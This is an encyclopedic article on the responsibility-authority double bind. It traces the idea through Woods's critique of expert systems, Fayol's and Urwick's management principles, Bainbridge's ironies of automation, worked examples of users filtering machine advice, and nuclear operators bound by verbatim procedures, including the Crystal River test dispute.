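# The responsibility-authority double bind: answering for outcomes one lacks the authority to control

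## What the double bind is and the ideas it grew from

The responsibility-authority double bind is a situation in which people answer for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think are necessary. For example, a hotel clerk on the night shift may have a guest with no bed because of a double booking, while the booking software holds the only empty room for a traveller who may never come. The clerk can be blamed for either choice. If the clerk bypasses the software and the traveller arrives, the clerk has broken a rule and lost a customer. But if the clerk leaves the room reserved and the traveller never comes, a guest has been turned away while a room stood empty.

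The name comes from cognitive systems engineering, a field that took shape in the early 1980s and studies people and machines as one working system. David Woods used it in a 1985 article, *Cognitive Technologies*, to warn about computer programs that hand their users finished solutions. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues defined it fully in *Behind Human Error* (1994), a report on accidents and the people who get blamed for them. They write that practitioners are in a double bind when they "have the responsibility for the outcome but lack the authority" to do what they think it requires. Whatever the practitioners choose, they can be accused of error in hindsight and penalized for it. The bind arises especially when staff must simply follow procedures imposed from a distance, or when machines work out the diagnosis and the plan by themselves.

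Woods and colleagues acknowledged that the research was limited but considered it consistent. It suggested that separating authority from responsibility makes an operation less able to cope with surprises its plans don't cover.

The definition covers actions that practitioners *see* as necessary, and they can be mistaken. An operator fits it whether a safety device stops them from saving the plant or from doing something disastrous. So the definition describes an unfair and probably fragile way of arranging work, but it does not establish whether giving the operator more power would have improved the result.

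The bind also differs from an ordinary conflict of goals. Woods and colleagues describe an anaesthetist who finds a hint of an undiagnosed condition before surgery. More tests would cost money, delay the day's operations and annoy the surgeon, but going ahead without them would reduce the margin of safety. The choice is hard, but the anaesthetist has the authority to make it. It would become a double bind if the hospital forbade the tests and then disciplined the anaesthetist when the patient came to harm.

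### Kinds of responsibility and authority

Responsibility here means accountability for an outcome. It may be formal, as when a court, licensing board or employer imposes a penalty, or informal, as when colleagues or newspapers blame someone. The word can also mean an assigned task ("checking the valves is her responsibility") or causation ("ice was responsible for the crash"), and these senses are easy to confuse in arguments about automation. A designer can give a machine the task of holding an aircraft's altitude, but nobody can penalize the machine if it fails.

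Authority is the right and the power to decide and act. A person can have the right without the power. For example, an operator may be entitled to overrule a computer but lack the time to do it or enough information to know when to. Woods and colleagues therefore write of *effective* authority, which a person can use in practice. The aviation researcher Charles Billings insisted that anyone who remains responsible for safety must have this kind of authority.

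An organisation can also reduce effective authority without changing its rules. Woods and colleagues mention the "implicit but very clear message" that the US Navy sent its commanders by treating two captains differently. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with missiles, and the ship had not fired in its defence. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The navy reprimanded the captain of the *Stark* and did not punish the captain of the *Vincennes*. Commanders kept their formal right to wait before firing, but using it now looked riskier for their careers.

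Aviation also uses the term control authority to describe which agent or subsystem drives a control surface or flight parameter, and how strongly. It refers only to physical influence, not to who is formally in charge. A stabilising system that can move a helicopter's controls through perhaps a tenth of their travel has low control authority. A captain can have full legal authority over a flight while a motor has more control authority than the captain over part of the aircraft.

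### The management rule

Henri Fayol, a mining engineer who ran a large French mining company from 1888 to 1918, made the link between authority and responsibility one of his fourteen principles of management in 1916. The summary *General Principles of Management (Henri Fayol)* gives his definition of authority as the right to give orders and the power to exact obedience. Reshef's account of the principle, in *General and Industrial Management*, describes responsibility as the natural consequence of authority, arising wherever someone exercises it. Fayol's rule is therefore that whoever has authority must answer for how they use it. OpenStax's *Administrative and bureaucratic management*, a current textbook chapter, still teaches that responsibility follows from authority.

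The British management writer Lyndall Urwick reversed Fayol's rule. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *Lyndall Urwick*, he called it unsatisfactory and inequitable to hold people accountable for an activity without giving them the necessary authority. He wrote that responsibility and authority should be "coterminous and coequal" at all levels. The double bind violates Urwick's version of the rule, while people who make decisions without answering for them violate Fayol's. Automation tends to cause both problems at once, because the authority an operator loses has usually gone to someone else, often a designer whom nobody will hold accountable for what happens on a particular shift.

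The Business Professor's *Urwick's 10 Principles of Organization* lists the matching of authority and responsibility as the principle of "correspondence". It also lists Urwick's principle that a superior's responsibility for a subordinate's acts is absolute. The two principles are compatible as long as the superior can give the subordinate orders. If the subordinate is replaced by a machine that the superior cannot redirect in time, the superior remains absolutely responsible but no longer has matching authority.

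Fayol had noticed a related difficulty among people. Sometimes following the chain of command conflicts with the good of the business, and the employee cannot reach a superior for advice. He thought such an employee should have the courage to act in the general interest. Reshef's summary adds the condition that superiors must already have set the example. If they have not, the employee is in roughly the same position as the hotel clerk.

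### Bateson's double bind

The term "double bind" comes from psychiatry. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, with Don Jackson, Jay Haley and John Weakland, introduced it in 1956 in *Toward a Theory of Schizophrenia*. It described the situation of a person, typically a child, who repeatedly receives an order backed by a threat of punishment, along with a second message, often in tone or gesture, that contradicts the order and also carries a threat. The person can neither leave the relationship nor comment on the contradiction. In the paper's best-known case, a young man in hospital puts his arm round his visiting mother's shoulders, and she stiffens. He takes his arm away, and she asks whether he has stopped loving her. He blushes, and she tells him not to be so afraid of his feelings. The theory has found little support as an explanation of schizophrenia, but the phrase is now used for any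 situation in which every available response brings a penalty.

Woods and colleagues do not cite Bateson where they define their own term, and they use the phrase more loosely. Bateson's bind involves communication between people who are close to each other. The engineering version can occur without anyone sending mixed messages, because the contradiction is in the job's design. The people caught in it can often describe it clearly, and they can complain, resign or quietly work around it.

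The timing of the penalty also differs. The mother in the hospital rebukes her son at once, whatever he does, whereas a plant operator faces a penalty only if things turn out badly. With luck, either of the operator's choices may pass without comment, and an organisation can run for years this way without noticing the bind.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a job a machine should take over. The field's founding document is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report on the future of air traffic control. Ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, compared what people and machines could do and produced a list of eleven statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function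 allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list, which in substance runs as follows.

| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
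| Keeping a great deal in memory for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues were more careful than a literal reading of their list suggests. Taken literally, it means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people, but they warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do.

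Their chapter has a heading about the division of responsibility between men and machines, but "responsibility" there means jobs. None of the eleven statements concerns who answers when the divided work goes wrong. The report comes closer to that question when it discusses dividing work among people. Fitts and colleagues wanted a clear division of primary responsibilities between the humans in the system. They also wanted decisions made near the source of the information, so that pilots would decide about ice and fuel while controllers planned the flow of traffic.

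They also proposed checking equipment that would make it impossible to break a basic safety rule, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Such equipment removes authority on purpose. Whether it creates a double bind depends on whether the controller still answers for the collisions it fails to prevent, which the proposal does not settle.

De Winter and Dodou recount several criticisms of the list. In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan agreed that the facts in such lists were all correct, but objected that once engineers describe a person in terms that suit a machine, they can always build a machine to do the job, so the method ends up designing people out. Sidney Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because automating one task changes what people are good and bad at in the others, often unexpectedly. They wanted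 designers to ask how the machine could become a good team player instead of asking who does what.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that captures the main regularity of automation. They also object, fairly, that theories of teamwork give no guidance on whether to automate a given function. But their long inventory of what the list omits, from job satisfaction to organisational culture, leaves out accountability. A designer can assign every task on the list to a person or a machine without making anyone responsible for the outcome. In practice, responsibility then falls to the person, because an employer or a court cannot penalise the machine.

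Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are harsher in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, arguing that from Fitts onward the field has measured people against machines and treated human variability as a defect. Part of their evidence is weak. They attribute to Fitts the remark that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", but the 1951 foreword quotes it from a nineteenth-century textbook to illustrate an older outlook. The foreword then welcomes the opposite principle, that engineers should make machines to suit people.

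In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens to the person who gets the leftover tasks. She observed that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator usually keeps two duties, watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both.

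Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who was experienced a few years ago may be a novice when taking over, just when the plant is malfunctioning and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant's current state fades even faster. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called to an automated plant by an alarm has no time to do this.

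A further irony is that the operator must monitor the computer's decisions but cannot verify them as it makes them, because the owners installed it to decide faster than a person and on more variables. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the task, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve the computer's answers. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She described the job as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire or keep up the qualities needed to handle the responsibility. She reported that managers at one automated plant had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

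Bainbridge wrote about skill and attention and did not frame the problem as one of authority, but her operators show how people can lose effective authority without being forbidden to act. They have full permission to take over, but the design of their job denies them the practice and up-to-date knowledge they would need to use it effectively. Fitts and colleagues anticipated part of this in 1951, when they judged people to be poor monitors of machines and doubted that a controller could step in during an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand.

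### Joint systems and their two ends

In 1983, the year of Bainbridge's paper, Erik Hollnagel and Woods proposed a different unit of study in *Cognitive systems engineering* (reprinted in a journal in 1999). The paper set their approach apart from older work on people and machines, which dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side. Woods explained two years later that a cognitive system pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change what it does. People are cognitive systems, and so are some computer programs. A joint cognitive system is a person and a machine treated as a single system. Its designers should judge it by its joint performance, which ought to exceed what either part could manage alone.

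This answers Jordan's worry, since the person and the machine are no longer rivals for each task. But it makes the question of accountability more pressing, because only the human members of the system are penalized for how the whole system performs, and some are penalized far more than others.

Woods and colleagues describe that unevenness using two terms from the psychologist James Reason. The sharp end is the people who act directly on the hazardous process, such as pilots, nurses and plant operators. The blunt end is the managers, designers, regulators and suppliers who shape the conditions in which those people work. Decisions at the blunt end create resources and constraints for the sharp end, often long before anything happens. Suppose an airport de-ices its aircraft before they join the queue for take-off. The fluid loses its effect while they wait, but a crew that goes back for more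 loses its place. The airport's designers created this dilemma, and each crew has to resolve it. Crews have at times accepted too long a delay between de-icing and take-off, and ice has contributed to failed take-offs.

Shifting blame to the blunt end can still mean judging with hindsight, as the parable that opens *Behind Human Error* illustrates. An operator types the wrong number and the machine blows up. Some "reputedly enlightened people" blame the managers and designers instead of the operator. The managers protest that they typed nothing and had deadlines and budgets to meet. When a small voice in the crowd reminds the enlightened people that they are judging with hindsight, they do not know what to say.

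## Expert systems whose advice can only be accepted or rejected

An expert system is a computer program that applies rules gathered from human specialists to problems such as choosing an antibiotic or finding a fault in a machine. Woods had such programs in mind when he named the double bind in 1985, and he explained the danger using a "hypothetical computer consultant". Its designers focused on making its answers usually correct and gave less priority to how people would work with it.

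The user starts the expert system and collects each piece of data it asks for. The system then displays a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, which is generally a justification of that solution, but must finally either act on the solution or override it. Woods observed that this reverses the usual idea of an interface. The designers have not automated gathering the data or carrying out the decision, so the user does both and becomes the link between the machine and its surroundings.

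Woods left readers to judge how closely real systems of the day matched this picture. He added that developers had built some this way and that there was considerable commercial pressure to build more.

### Whether the user can really override the machine

The user of an expert system answers for the outcome and has, in principle, the authority to reject any solution. Woods asked whether that authority exists in practice, since the user has had little part in the reasoning and can only accept or reject a finished answer. He predicted that users would escape this position in one of two ways. Some would reject all of the system's answers, perhaps by finding or inventing grounds for calling it unreliable. Others would accept them all, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. The system is useless if its user rejects everything, and a user who accepts everything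 no longer checks it, though the organisation may still believe that somebody does.

People who consult a human specialist seldom face this double bind. Woods noted that they generally hand over authority and responsibility together, and the specialist takes charge of the case. An expert system can take over the problem-solving, but the responsibility stays with the person who consulted it.

Woods quoted a 1984 account of engineers who designed integrated circuits with a program. An engineer could leave the whole job to the program or do all of it by hand. If the program left five wires unconnected, the engineer had to connect them without knowing why it had placed the other parts where it did, which meant rethinking the problem from the beginning. The engineer had to do whatever the program could not, as Bainbridge had found in industrial plants.

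The consultant's solution is often a list of possible diagnoses, each with a score. The user must decide whether to act on the highest-scoring diagnosis or on a less likely one with worse consequences. Woods warned that the scores can mislead because the usual methods of calculating them support only a ranking. A user who sees 0.8 for one fault and 0.4 for another may conclude that the first is twice as likely, when the method can establish only that it is more likely.

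When users rejected a program's solutions, designers tended to see a problem with the users, separate from the program's technical quality. Woods thought rejection was more often a symptom of a bad arrangement in which the machine controlled the exchange. His most telling example is a 1983 proposal by Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber to let physicians enter the facts they thought important "even if they are not used internally". The physician would appear to influence the diagnosis but have no effect on it.

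Woods cited two earlier works as evidence that the bind already occurred. Fitter and Sime observed it in 1980 with decision aids that offered solutions without using artificial intelligence. A 1976 report for British Steel and the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens described it at a mill that rolls hot steel into strip, where engineers had increased the automation but neglected the operators' new role as supervisors. These citations suggest that the bind did not depend on artificial intelligence. They don't show how common it was, and Woods gave no details or figures from either work.

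### Technicians with a troubleshooting program

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians troubleshooting with an expert system. The program controlled the work through questions and answers, much as the hypothetical consultant did. Woods and colleagues later described this form of interaction as "very brittle in the face of complicating factors", meaning that it worked poorly when events departed from what its designers expected. The complicating factors were new situations, special conditions, mistakes in following the program's instructions, and bugs in the program.

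Suppose a technician measures the voltage at the wrong terminal and types in the reading. The program uses that number to choose its next question, and each later question may lead further from the fault. Somebody who understands the equipment might notice that the questions no longer make sense, but the design gives the technician no task except to fetch data. A technician who wants to reason about the fault has to do so separately and cannot feed that reasoning back into the session.

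In a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman, which Woods and colleagues also describe, people who assembled an electrical circuit from a list of steps alone made more errors than people whose instructions also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function. This helps explain why fetching information and carrying out steps for an expert system prepares people poorly to catch its mistakes.

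Woods had criticised this kind of system in 1985 before helping to run the troubleshooting study, so the study was not an independent test. Its finding also concerns performance more than blame. It supports the claim by Woods and colleagues that users must do more than the design allows for, but it is weaker support for the prediction that users will reject all of the system's advice or accept all of it.

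### How hindsight finds fault

In their 1994 report Woods and colleagues were more exact about the blame. They argued that the machine takes over effective authority by controlling the process of solving the problem, while the practitioner remains responsible for the diagnosis. Presenting the machine's solution as mere "advice" does not change this. After a bad outcome, a reviewer can fault the practitioner on any of three grounds:

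- The practitioner rejected the machine's solution, and it was correct.
- The practitioner followed the machine's solution, and it was wrong.
- The practitioner was right to distrust the machine's solution but failed to solve the problem without it.

A practitioner who spots the machine's mistake is still at risk, because knowing that a diagnosis is wrong does not reveal the right one. The practitioner may have to start looking for it late, after spending a session collecting data for the program.

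The reviewer knows how the case ended, but the practitioner had to judge from incomplete data. Woods and colleagues give the example of the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood and can be unreliable when blood flow is poor. An anaesthetist who sees a reading of 80% has to decide whether the patient is short of oxygen or the reading is wrong, though the answer may look obvious afterwards.

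Some accusations of this type are fair. A technician who ignores a correct diagnosis out of resentment, or accepts an absurd one without looking at it, has clearly done badly. Woods and colleagues object to reviewers who infer bad judgement from a bad result. A reviewer who asked what the practitioner could have known at the time might clear them on all three grounds.

### How good a filter the user has to be

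Woods described the user's job as filtering the machine's solutions, letting the good ones through and stopping the bad ones. In 1985, he wrote, researchers knew very little about what makes people good or bad at this.

A hypothetical machine gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 cases. Its user rejects 10% of the correct answers. After rejecting any answer, the user works on the case alone and gets it right 70% of the time. The table compares a user who rejects 60% of the machine's 100 wrong answers with one who rejects 30%.

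| Invented example: cases that end correctly | User catches 60% of errors | User catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right, user accepts | 810 | 810 |
| Machine right, user rejects but solves the case alone | 63 | 63 |
| Machine wrong, user rejects and solves the case alone | 42 | 21 |
| Total for the pair | 915 | 894 |
| Machine with no user | 900 | 900 |

The user who filters better adds 15 correct answers, while the one who filters worse loses six. Each rejects 90 of the machine's correct answers and then solves only 63 of those cases, a loss of 27. To offset that loss, a user who solves 70% of rejected cases has to catch about 39% of the machine's errors.

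In general, let *a* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *r* the share of its correct answers that the user rejects, *c* the share of its errors that the user catches, and *s* the user's success rate alone. The user improves on the machine only if

*s* × *c* × (1 − *a*) > (1 − *s*) × *r* × *a*.

The left side is the user's gain from correcting errors, and the right side is the loss from rejecting correct answers. As the machine improves, the gains shrink and the losses grow. If the machine were right in 990 cases of 1,000, the same user would lose about 30 of them and could correct at most seven errors, even by catching all ten. To do more good than harm, this user would have to reject fewer than 2.4% of the correct answers.

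Users who override more often can therefore improve or worsen the result, depending on how well they tell good answers from bad.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), written in the late 1980s, reaches a similar conclusion about a less capable machine. The aid is right 70% of the time, and the user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but can't tell which half is better. Considering and rejecting advice takes time, so the user's success rate falls to 40% on the rejected cases. Together, the user and the aid are right 55% of the time, less often than either alone.

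Some ability to tell good advice from bad helps, though perhaps less than expected. When the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, the pair's accuracy rises to 66%. That is better than the user would do alone, but below the 70% the user would get by accepting everything. Lehner and colleagues found a better result for users who judge their own abilities instead of the machine's. These users first decide whether to handle a case alone and, if not, accept the aid's answer. If their self-assessments are right 70% of the time and take no time to make, the pair's accuracy is 74%.

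Both sets of figures assume that the user does equally well on the cases the machine gets right and the ones it gets wrong. This is doubtful if the machine imitates human experts, since it and the user may fail on the same cases. Lehner and colleagues found that such overlap usually had little effect in the problems they tried, but it can matter when the margin is thin. If the better filter in the invented example could solve only 40% of the cases that the machine got wrong, the pair's total would drop from 915 to 897, again below the machine alone.

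Users filter an expert system's advice better when they know where the system is weak. Lehner and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Lehner and Zirk in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked could greatly improve performance. They also suggest building in rules that flag cases where the user should probably ignore the advice, such as those with much missing data. Developers are best placed to supply this knowledge but have reasons not to. Lehner and colleagues remark that developers are unlikely to advertise their products' weaknesses. Woods had heard developers worry that a series of explanations might reveal enough to help a competitor. Some also feared that a user who learned too much about diagnosis from the program might leave and start a competing business. In such cases the blunt end withholds information that the sharp end needs to use its authority well.

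Woods argued that users need some expertise to recognise a bad answer, and asked how they would acquire or keep it while a machine did the diagnosing. One remedy is for users to solve each problem themselves and then compare their answer with the machine's. This keeps them in practice, but they do most of the work the machine was supposed to save them. When the answers differ, they still have to choose one and take responsibility for the choice.

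### How penalties change the user's choice

So far the user has only been trying to get as many cases right as possible. A user who expects punishment for mistakes also has to weigh the penalties. Woods suggested modelling the filter with two quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well the user can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence the user needs before rejecting an answer. Penalties can change the criterion without improving sensitivity.

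In the invented example, the user who catches 60% of the machine's errors still has 85 cases that end badly. In 40 of these the user accepted a machine error, and the other 45 are failed overrides, in which the user rejected the machine's answer and then got the case wrong. Suppose the user gets one point of blame for an accepted error, because the machine was wrong too. If a failed override also brings one point, the user gets 85 points by filtering and would get 100 by accepting everything, so filtering is the better choice. If management doubles the penalty for failed overrides, filtering brings 130 points and accepting everything still brings 100. It is then safer for the user to stop filtering, even though the organisation would lose 15 correct answers.

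A cautious user could override only when fairly sure that the machine is wrong. With the doubled penalty, an override is worth the risk only if the user thinks the chance of a machine error is above 60%, and with a triple penalty, above 90%. Once the penalty for a failed override is more than three and a third times the penalty for an accepted error, accepting is always the better choice, even for a user who is certain that the machine is wrong. With a penalty of four points, for example, an override with a 30% chance of failing loses 1.2 points on average, while passing on an answer known to be wrong loses one. Woods predicted this surrender, in which the user does not override "regardless of circumstances".

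The opposite imbalance can lead the user to reject every answer. If he can't tell good answers from bad, this is his best choice when accepting a machine error is more than three times as bad for him as a failed override. Together, he and the machine then get 700 cases right, while the machine alone would have gotten 900.

These calculations assume a user who cares only about blame, which is too cynical a view of most technicians and doctors. Real penalties are also irregular, and few people could quantify them. But anyone who gives blame some weight will lean in the same direction. Later experiments on medical AI have measured how people expect others to judge them for rejecting or following a machine's advice.

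### Machine output as evidence

Woods's alternative was to stop treating the machine's output as a solution. He drew partly on a model he had developed with the psychologist Robert Sorkin. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed two decision makers in series, such as an automatic alarm and the operator who responds to it. The alarm goes off when the readings pass a threshold, and the operator then examines the data and decides whether something is wrong. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair, because their joint performance also depends on how the operator monitors and how much other work the operator has.

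The threshold for an alarm affects how likely the alarm is to be real. Suppose a fault is present on 10 of 1,000 occasions. A sensitive setting catches nine of the faults and raises 90 false alarms, so one alarm in eleven is real. A stricter setting catches seven and raises seven false alarms, so half the alarms are real. A busy operator may check every alarm under the stricter setting but begin to skip some under the sensitive one. If a skipped alarm turns out to be real, the operator answers for it, even though a designer chose the threshold.

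Woods concluded from this work that a person should treat the machine's output as evidence or testimony and weigh it alongside everything else. The person needs to know the machine's tendencies, as they would with a witness. Woods noted that the evidence quickly loses value if the machine is biased for or against reporting an event, even when it is a sensitive detector.

Woods found a model for good advice in studies by Alty and Coombs of people who took computer problems to a university's advisers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser kept control, asked for particular facts and offered a solution with little explanation of how he or she had reached it. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one that had brought the person there. In the better meetings, the two shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods wanted programs to support this sort of work.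 A program might criticise a user's plan, warning of a side effect or a missing precondition, or display the problem in a way that helped the user reason about it. The user would stay in charge, and the machine would act more like a member of staff.

*Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992) takes up the same idea, which it calls cooperative problem-solving. It proposes that user and system share the decisions, in proportions that depend on the user's knowledge, the user's goals and the kind of task. It also notes that cooperation needs much richer communication than traditional expert systems provide.

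This restores some effective authority. A technician who has drawn up a plan knows the reasons for it and can change one part without discarding the rest, which the hypothetical consultant's user could not do. The technician may not decide better as a result, however. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning* reports a test with 30 airline pilots in which differences in the system's design strongly influenced how the pilots reasoned and how well they performed. A cooperative program can thus influence the decisions of the person in charge, and a pilot may not notice that a tool's layout has narrowed the options they consider.

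*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that operators shift their criterion toward an aid's diagnosis, but by less than they should. Lehner and colleagues argue that their arithmetic applies to partial analyses as well as to complete solutions. Warnings and reminders can also be mistaken, and a user who cannot tell which warnings to trust still has to decide whether to accept or reject each one.

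The redesign also leaves the penalties unchanged. With slight rewording, Woods and colleagues' three grounds for blame still apply. The user can be blamed for ignoring a warning that was right, heeding one that was wrong, or rightly dismissing one and then failing anyway. The user's position may even become harder to defend, because a user who was in charge throughout cannot claim, as someone who overruled a finished solution could, that the program left no other choice. If the program keeps a log, it will also contain the dismissed warning.

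## A nuclear plant that demanded verbatim compliance with procedures

Woods and colleagues (1994) observed that a written procedure can put people in much the same position as an expert system does. Someone elsewhere works out the response in advance, and the people on the spot carry it out and answer for the result. One of their two main examples of the double bind is a nuclear power plant where no machine had taken over anyone's decisions.

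### The policy and the people under it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Many analysts blamed human error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, drew up an action plan of more than 100 items and encouraged utilities to write detailed, comprehensive work procedures. Managers at one plant went further and demanded "verbatim compliance", requiring staff to follow every written procedure word for word.

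Woods and colleagues summarise Larry Hirschhorn's 1993 study of this plant. Workers had great difficulty obeying the policy. The procedures were inevitably incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and situations arose that their writers had not foreseen.

More careful writing would have helped only up to a point. Woods and colleagues argue that all language leaves gaps, which readers fill from their knowledge of the world and the writer's aims. Wording that covered every exception would take more resources than most organisations have and make the instructions harder to follow in ordinary cases. *Fission Stories #75*, a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says that giving the reason for a prohibition helps people apply it sensibly, but that adding reasons can turn a four-page procedure into a 90-page one.

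Safety measures with different purposes can also conflict. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation*, a 1987 critique, points out that security checks at a plant's entrance can delay experts whom operators need during an accident, as happened at Three Mile Island.

Operators, mechanics and technicians at Hirschhorn's plant could be fined personally for errors, yet they were unsure how much freedom of action they had. Hirschhorn wrote that they felt accountable for things "they can neither influence nor control". Personal fines were a real possibility in this period. In 1988 the NRC proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 of the 36 licensed operators at the Peach Bottom plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. Those fines were for sleeping on duty, which involves no dilemma about procedures.

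### Following, deviating or waiting

A worker whose procedure did not fit the job had three choices, and each could bring blame.

| Choice | What might go wrong | Ground for blame |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the procedure | The procedure is inadequate and the job turns out badly | The poor result |
| Deviate from it | The change causes rework, a financial loss or a hazard | Breaking the rule and adapting it badly |
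| Wait for permission to deviate | Work stops | Lost production |

Deviating from a procedure was a violation even when the procedure was wrong and the worker's change was an improvement. Workers could request a formal correction, but the process was slow and cumbersome. Woods and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a plant that granted changes freely might seem to undermine its own policy.

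The workers responded with what Hirschhorn called a "covert work system", which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". This kept the plant running, but it probably also kept bad procedures in place, because managers who do not hear about a deviation have no reason to correct the text. If an unreported deviation went wrong, the worker had broken a written rule and could not point to anyone who had approved the deviation.

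### A test without permission at Crystal River

A dispute at Crystal River 3, a nuclear plant in Florida, shows what these choices can involve. The U.S. Department of Labor Administrative Review Board's *Final Decision and Order* (1998), which ruled on whether the company had unlawfully punished whistleblowers, describes the dispute. The Board decided the case without a trial, so its account rests largely on the operators' complaint.

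The plant had a tank of water with hydrogen above it, part of a safety system that kept the reactor supplied with cooling water. In April 1993 the company replaced a fixed limit on the hydrogen pressure with a curve that allowed more pressure when the tank held more water. Managers told the operators to keep the pressure at the maximum the curve allowed. One control-room crew, led by David Fields, thought this was unsafe, but the engineering department assured them it was safe. In May 1994 a scheduled test produced data that supported the crew's doubts. A colleague reported the data, and managers repeated their instruction. On 2 September a draft memorandum described the curve as safe and proposed closing the matter.

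On the nights of 4 and 5 September, the crew ran their own tests without telling managers or the NRC. They raised the pressure with the tank at its highest water level and then drained the tank, leaving an alarm light on for more than half an hour each time. Their data helped show that the curve was wrong and that the plant had at times run outside its design limits.

The company fired Fields and his assistant, Robert Weiss, for violating procedures and for failing to disclose the first test for nearly 11 months. The NRC penalised the company, partly for routinely exceeding the curve. It took no formal action against the operators but told them that "the ends cannot justify the means".

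Following instructions had meant running a reactor with too little margin, asking had brought only reassurance, and two men lost their jobs for deviating. However, the Board found that they could still have gone to higher managers or to the NRC's regional office or headquarters, and an NRC inspector had already suggested a formal complaint. It ruled that they had acted recklessly, because Fields and Weiss themselves believed that a loss of coolant at such high pressure could be catastrophic.

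The ruling is persuasive about the tests, because the crew were right about the curve but proved it by deliberately creating the condition they feared. That doesn't mean they had enough authority before September. Authority to make a plant safer is much easier to justify than authority to test its limits, and permission to keep the pressure lower while engineers rechecked the curve would have met the crew's concern without an experiment.

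### Two opposite errors

Woods and colleagues report that studies published in 1987 found two problems among nuclear operators using paper instructions in simulated and actual accidents. Some operators kept following the rules by rote after circumstances had changed. Others correctly recognised that the standard response was inadequate but failed to adapt it effectively, for example because they missed a side effect.

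Measures against one error can encourage the other. If managers punish a crew for a botched improvisation, other crews will be more inclined to follow the procedure even when it no longer fits. If they then punish a crew for following it blindly, crews will be more inclined to improvise. As with expert systems, penalties make people more or less willing to depart from the standard answer but do not help them judge whether it is right, which requires understanding what each step is for.

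These studies classified the problems that operators had. They did not count how often following the procedure prevented an accident, so they cannot show that looser rules would have been safer overall.

### Authority at the blunt end

*Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) traces such dilemmas to the blunt end, which also influences how well practitioners are trained and how easily they can reach specialists during an incident. At Hirschhorn's plant, managers decided how strictly staff had to follow the procedures and how hard it was to change them. Workers answered for what happened when work practices failed, even though managers had the authority over those practices.

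Nobody has to intend this result. Regulators want written evidence that a plant is under control, managers want to satisfy the regulators, and a slow review process prevents careless changes. Cook and Woods also point to statistics that make stricter rules look necessary. Surveys had attributed 70% to 82% of anaesthetic incidents to the human element and more than 70% of aviation incidents to crew error. Organisations usually respond by enforcing standard practices or automating. But reviewers make these attributions in hindsight, and they may be counting operators who were caught in a double bind. If managers then add procedures, the next operator has more rules that might not fit the situation.

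Plant managers can be in a similar position with their regulator. *Responses to Externally Induced Innovation* (Marcus, 1988) studied 13 American plants after the NRC proposed that newly licensed plants have five full-time safety engineers independent of production. Five rule-bound plants did what the NRC expected and little more, while eight autonomous plants adapted the idea or began acting on it before they had to. In 1982 the rule-bound plants averaged 109 reported safety events each, and the autonomous plants averaged 45.

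The interviews suggest why literal compliance might achieve little. At the plants that copied the NRC's design exactly, the safety engineers worked in the parking lot and needed visitors' badges to enter. One manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations and held his finger and thumb a quarter of an inch apart to show how many the plant had acted on.

Marcus took seriously the possibility that a poor safety record may have left managers at the rule-bound plants little freedom, since the NRC was less likely to grant them exceptions. Those plants had already averaged 93 events in 1981, against 49 at the others. Literal compliance also let their managers shift some blame to the regulator. Marcus still found an effect in 1982 after allowing for the previous year's record, but 13 plants are too few to settle the matter. His study also concerns managers' freedom, and an operator in the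 middle of a procedure may need much less.

### What strict procedures achieve

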